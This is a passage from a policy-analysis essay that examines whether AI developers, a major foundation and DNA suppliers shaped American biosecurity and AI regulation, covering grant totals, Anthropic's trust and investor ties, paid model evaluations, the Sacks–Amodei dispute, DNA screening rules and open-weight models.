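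However, AI companies did not act as a bloc, and the administration did not always do what they wanted. The Brennan Center reports that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. The Commerce Department also restricted one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had closer ties to the network than any other developer, so government favour towards the company is unlikely to explain why screening survived.

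The DNA suppliers didn't get everything they wanted either. A rule that covers only federally funded buyers still leaves careful firms competing with careless ones for private customers. Those customers also matter for security, since an attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant, and the network's members have asked for the rule to cover them. If persuasion, security and commercial interest all favoured a universal rule, the gap most likely remains because of the limits on presidential authority that also constrained Biden in 2023. A president can attach conditions to research grants, but binding private buyers requires legislation, such as the bill Senators Cotton and Klobuchar have proposed.

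## Who paid the experts and what companies supplied and gained

Many of the people who carried the network's advice into government worked for organisations that one foundation supported. Open Philanthropy, which also paid the salaries of Horizon fellows, began as a giving vehicle for the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

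### One foundation's grants

Open Philanthropy publishes a page on each grant, such as *RAND Corporation* and *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*. The table adds up the larger grants on such pages for three recipients, and may leave some out.

| Recipient | Grants (millions of dollars) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | 55.0 (January 2019), 8.0 (January 2021), 38.9 (August 2021) | 101.9 |
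| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 16.0 (January 2017), 20.2 (September 2019), 10.0 (2023) | 46.2 |
| RAND | 5.5 (April 2023), 10.5 (October 2023), 2.5 (2024), 6.0 (after July 2024) | 24.5 |

An article on CSET's website also puts the think tank's total above 100 million dollars, while the Washington Examiner gives 97 million for the same years. Only the Johns Hopkins grants came from the foundation's biosecurity programme. The others came from its work on risks from advanced AI, so most of this money went to organisations that worked on biology as one subject among several.

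### Choosing people and changing their work

The size of a grant is weak evidence of whether it changed anyone's advice. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* explains why the foundation backed Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. He was well qualified, having run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. The foundation also thought him unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies, and believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

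Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy gave CSET another 38.9 million dollars. After he took over RAND, the foundation made gifts there for him to spend at his discretion. Its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records that he put one of them into that center. A donor gives up much of its control when it lets the recipient choose the projects, but it needs less control if the recipient shares its outlook.

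The 2017 grant to Johns Hopkins changed what experts there worked on. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), the center did not rank global catastrophic risks as highly as the foundation did, but was open to its continuing input. The center planned to devote about a third of its funding and staff time to those risks. The foundation expected the grant to raise the center's yearly budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. A third of the new budget is about $2.7 million, almost exactly the increase. In effect, the foundation paid for a programme on its own priority, and the center's other work could continue at about its old size.

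That grant shifted the center's agenda, which is different from changing its conclusions. The foundation listed the Delphi study by Boddie and colleagues among the center's most valuable earlier work, and that study had found experts sharply divided over the chance of an attack. A funder that wanted only alarming results would have had little reason to praise it.

The foundation also expected the grant to make the center more independent, because the center had relied heavily on government grants and contracts. But the grant, 16 million dollars over three years, comes to about two-thirds of the center's new budget. It made the center freer to criticise officials but gave it more to lose by disagreeing with its main donor.

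Sometimes the same person was a funder at one time and an expert at another. Jaime Yassif was the programme officer whose good opinion of the center helped it win the grant, and she later co-edited NTI's collection on biological weapons. When people move between a foundation and the groups that work in its field, it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

The proposal to tie research funding to DNA screening is about ten years older than the earliest grant in the table, so the foundation's grants can't have been its source. They may still help explain why so many people could work on it full-time.

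The dates are weaker evidence in the case of AI. In 2019 the foundation worried that heavy regulation of AI could be premature, and that CSET might encourage it by drawing attention to the subject. Four years later, Jeff Alstott of RAND was circulating a plan to license advanced AI. If the foundation changed its mind first and the experts it supported followed, that would support the interest group account. But AI also improved greatly over those years, which would have given independent experts a reason to change their advice. Distinguishing between these explanations would require dated statements from the same experts before and after they were funded.

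These grants therefore look more like selecting experts than buying their opinions. The foundation found people who already shared its concerns and gave them staff, time and access to officials. That can still mislead a government, as in the hypothetical field of 100 experts.

### Ties to Anthropic

A donor who owns part of an AI company has a more direct stake in AI rules. The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. His foundation was already funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so the investment can't have caused his interest in the subject. Grants made after 2021 are more open to suspicion, because by then he stood to profit from policies that helped the company.

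In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit personally, but the conflict may remain. Unless the charity sells the shares, it has more to give away whenever Anthropic does well, so the groups that depend on its grants also have a stake in the company's success.

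Open Philanthropy and Anthropic also have a family connection. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky also served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

More money may soon come from Anthropic's employees, who say they will give away billions of dollars. Transformer writes that the organisations likely to benefit still remember the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had backed efforts to reduce the dangers of AI, and FTX had invested 500 million dollars in Anthropic. A biosecurity group that accepted gifts from Anthropic's employees would rely on donors whose wealth depends on a company it wants regulated.

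Matheny was the closest link between Anthropic and RAND. He was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was intended to balance stockholders' interests against the public's. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* states that the company designed the trust to insulate trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a notice reproduced in an online post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Ted Cruz still called him a current trustee in the September 2024 letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published.

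But Cruz's concern about the earlier period is fair. His letter cites an Anthropic announcement dated 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified in the Senate, so Matheny appears to have been a trustee while RAND was helping with Biden's order. He had no shares to profit from, but a seat on a company's trust can create loyalty and familiarity, which is how cultural capture is supposed to work.

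Alstott of RAND wanted a licensing scheme, which Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed, so Anthropic doesn't appear to have written RAND's advice. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported licensing, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Showing that OpenAI influenced RAND's advice would require evidence that the company changed what Alstott recommended, and McCauley's roles at both organizations aren't enough to show that.

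### Paying for tests

A group that tests AI models has a different conflict of interest if the developers pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. An agency that was too strict could lose customers, so it had a reason to be lenient even if nobody asked it to lie. An evaluator that charges AI companies for biological tests is in a similar position. Even an evaluator that charges nothing may need a company's goodwill to test the company's next model. A company can cite a group's test in a system card without stating whether it paid for the test or how much.

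Active Site limited this problem in its laboratory trial by taking money from both the developers' Frontier Model Forum and the campaigners at Sentinel Bio. Funders with opposing interests are a better safeguard than a funder's assurance that it did not interfere. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance, so neither funder could change the definition of success after seeing the results.

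Philanthropists can also pay for testing directly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to monitor AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's share was about $17 million. RAND's *Canary* says the work includes biosecurity research and evaluating models before release. Grants this large can free testers from depending on company fees, but testers still need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models.

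### What officials can't see for themselves

An AI company decides who may test its model before release. After release, anyone can question the public version, but its safety filters block many questions about dangerous biology. If the model runs on the company's own computers, only the company can turn those filters off. The company also holds the records of its own tests and of users' attempts at misuse. Since Trump ended the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order, federal officials have mostly depended on what companies choose to share.

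This dependence can distort policy even if everyone is honest and every document officials receive is accurate. Suppose a company runs ten small tests of whether a model helps novices, and in five it does. Its scientists are surprised by those five results, check them carefully, and drop two that have real flaws. Nobody checks the five reassuring results, although two of them are just as flawed. Officials then see eight tests, of which three, or 38 per cent, show a danger. If the scientists had checked all ten results equally carefully, officials would have seen six tests, half of which showed a danger.

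The bias could also exaggerate the danger. A company proud of its reputation for safety might check reassuring results more strictly than alarming ones. Either way, officials would base policy on a record shaped by the company's expectations.

Neither example is capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because nobody intended to change policy. The effect on a rule could still be the same as if someone had intended it. It would become capture in their strict sense if the company noticed that its incomplete record was leading to rules it liked, and then worked to keep officials from getting a better record.

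Outside experts can face the same problem. A researcher who publishes a harsh assessment may worry about losing access to the next model, even if the company has never threatened this. Those who keep access may then be the ones who write more gently, and officials who want an independent view will naturally consult people who have recently tested the models.

Several checks exist, but each is incomplete:

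- Government testers can report bad news, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in December 2025. It still relies on developers for access to unreleased models.
- Laboratory trials measure what people can do, so they don't depend on a company's account of its model. They are slow, and a trial without safety filters needs the developers' cooperation.
- Models that anyone can download need nobody's permission to test. Results from them may not apply to the most capable models, if companies keep those on their own computers.
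- Committees such as the National Academies' can compare many studies but seldom produce new data about unreleased models.

Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Partly as a result, the British government began assessing the risks of losing access to the leading American models, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn 2026). The assessment concerns consumers and businesses, but a cutoff would also affect British biological testers.

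Drug regulation offers a partial solution. Companies usually run their own drug trials, but regulators can review the design beforehand and ask for all the results, including the disappointing ones. A similar rule for biological tests of AI would correct the bias in the example without making a government run every test.

### Sacks's charge and Amodei's replies

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied to a post by Jack Clark by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

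Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the accusation to safety groups. He accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week after Sacks's post with a long statement rebutting what he called inaccurate claims about the company's policies. Amodei said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximise the uses of AI that help people and minimise the harmful ones. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said his firm had invested in it.

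Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left his White House post. On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. Sacks said the company was using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open models.

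Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models. Sacks replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that models would have to wait for approval while China adopted no such constraints.

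Amodei's exemptions address the complaint about start-ups better than the complaint about medium-sized competitors, because they protect only the smallest companies. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of 65 billion dollars. The hypothetical testing duty, at 10 million dollars a year, would cost Anthropic about 0.015 per cent of its revenue, while a rival with revenue just above a 500-million-dollar exemption threshold would pay about 2 per cent.

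Kahn sides with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Amodei says the cost of computing already tends to concentrate the AI industry. If so, Anthropic has less need for a rule that keeps most companies out, which weakens the motive Sacks alleges.

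### Testing the charge

Carpenter and Moss would first ask Sacks to define the public interest. He has at least committed himself to a testable answer, that strict rules would slow American companies, hurt start-ups and help China. A critic who thinks a biological attack is the greater danger would weigh these effects differently.

They would then ask whether policy has moved towards Anthropic's interests and away from the public's. The table covers the main American measures on AI and biology, and California's general AI law, SB 53.

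| Measure | Who bears the cost | Company positions | What experts wanted beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duties for AI models (2023, withdrawn 2025) | Developers of the largest models and of large biological models | Altman favoured going further, with licensing. Clark opposed licensing | Independent assessments, with unsafe models held back |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Leading AI developers | Anthropic was the only major developer to back it | Not specific to biology |
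| Trump's order on advanced AI (2026) | Developers that volunteer for tests | Zuckerberg lobbied against an order | Compulsory tests |
| NSTM-6 on DNA screening (2026) | DNA suppliers and federally funded laboratories | Some suppliers wanted a rule for everyone | Coverage of private buyers |

By November 2026, no federal rule in the table imposed a binding duty on AI developers. SB 53 did, requiring more transparency from leading companies, including Anthropic. Such a law could still favour Anthropic if it was already publishing what the law required and its rivals weren't. Whether SB 53 did so depends on how each company's earlier practice compared with its new duties, which can't be inferred from the law's name or supporters.

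Anthropic clearly acted to influence policy by backing SB 53 and repeatedly opposing a federal proposal to block state AI regulation for ten years. To show capture, however, Sacks would need evidence that the company wanted these laws in order to exclude competitors and that California would probably have acted differently without it. No other major developer supported SB 53. That may have made Anthropic's backing unusually valuable to legislators, but it also suggests that the bill did not protect all the leading companies, since more of them would otherwise have been likely to support it.

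Anthropic has often failed to get the policies it wanted in Washington. The Washington Examiner reports that the company urged Trump to keep Biden's controls on chip exports, but his administration rescinded the rule. On biology, the federal government ended the reporting duties and left testing voluntary. The charge that Anthropic has captured biosecurity policy therefore fails mainly because the company did not get its way, though it may have tried to capture that policy.

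In most of these cases, experts asked for more than developers would accept. This is evidence that AI companies don't control the network's advice, though an interest group would also have kept asking for more.

### What DNA suppliers gain

NSTM-6 requires laboratories that receive federal life sciences money to buy from certified suppliers. Certified companies face less competition for those customers, and companies that can't afford certification lose them. Laboratories may pay higher prices. The winners and losers are easier to identify under NSTM-6 than under any of the AI rules, and some of the winners wanted a binding rule.

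This fits the bootleggers and Baptists story quite well. Suppliers have a commercial reason for wanting private buyers included and experts have a security reason, so we can't tell from their agreement on that point whose interests the rule serves. It is capture only if the suppliers also turned the rule away from the public interest, and the experts' main complaint is that the rule covers too little.

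Free screening software and publicly funded certification would help small suppliers and take away an advantage from large ones. If experts opposed these measures without a security reason, that would suggest regulatory capture.

Another industry pays for DNA screening, which benefits AI companies and could explain why they favour it. But the companies can't have invented screening to divert attention from their own models, because specialists proposed it before any of today's leading AI developers existed in its current form. It would be stronger evidence of company influence if experts who took company money began to present screening as a substitute for testing models.

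### Models that anyone can download

Sacks has a better case on open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Gopal and colleagues warned about such models in 2023, and the safeguards that experts favoured in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey required keeping the most advanced models proprietary.

Such a rule would help companies that sell access to models they run on their own computers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and would hurt developers whose business depends on open release. An exemption for companies with low revenue would help those developers only if it let them release dangerous models, which would defeat the rule's purpose. A government couldn't remove the commercial advantage by paying or reducing compliance costs, because the advantage doesn't come from those costs.

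The experts could still be right, because the technical problem is the same no matter who profits. But they need better evidence for such a rule than for DNA screening, since it would take useful tools away from researchers and small companies. The study by Gopal and colleagues had no control group, and Active Site's trial found no clear benefit for novices even with the safety filters off. Those results don't justify a general ban on models as capable as those in the trial. Later models, or evidence about skilled users, might justify restrictions on particular releases.

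None of the measures in the table forbids open release. Amodei says he favours "rules of the road" that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. Fair rules would test every model in the same way with its safeguards removed, and allow open release of any model that gave little help with biological weapons. Anthropic's position on a specific proposal of this kind would be better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation.

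Open-weight developers have interests too, since they gain if officials believe their models add little to the danger, and they may interpret weak evidence in their favor. Sacks presents the dispute as between central control and wide distribution, writing that his side considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". This is a serious argument about political power, but it leaves open how much a freely available model would help someone who wanted to cause biological harm.

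### What studies of comments and hearings add

Sacks says that Anthropic influences governments through fear. Two studies of formal channels, Senate hearings and written comments to agencies, give this claim little support, though neither study is specific to biology.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She identified three ideas that technology companies often promoted and senators accepted: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies had to lead it to protect American values. In her account, these ideas made slowing AI down or limiting the companies' power seem unrealistic.

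One Senate hearing is an example of experts asking for more. The witnesses were Amodei and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't expect a pause and compared the industry to a gold rush. The Senate heard the experts' warnings but did not take up the proposed pause.

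Leach's evidence that senators took their ideas from companies is weaker. She quotes an executive from the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor". But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive appeared at the third. Senators may have already held such beliefs, or learned them from companies outside the hearings. Her method shows which ideas the two groups shared, but establishing who persuaded whom would require evidence from before the hearings.

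Tran and colleagues' study of written comments found that companies cited less evidence than most other organisations did. But trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did in comments of equal length. The researchers suggest that the two divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case. A study limited to comments submitted under a company's own name would therefore miss some of the arguments made on its behalf.

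Companies that cite less evidence don't necessarily have less influence, because those that can meet officials privately have less need to cite it. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also point out that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

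Their study doesn't show that the experts are impartial either. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", people who widen the choices before officials, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But they did not record which policies each comment supported. A biosecurity group could cite laws, journal articles and government reports and use them all to argue for a single policy. Counting its references can't answer Haas's question about whether its advice would change with the evidence.

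Tran and colleagues also summarise an argument that is nearly the reverse of Sacks's. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies' technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit them. On this view, a developer might cite its own biological tests and safeguards as a reason for governments not to impose any. Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't fit this argument, but the federal government's return to voluntary testing does. A stronger test would be how a company responds when a legislature proposes to make its existing safety promises binding, with outside testers and penalties for breaking them.
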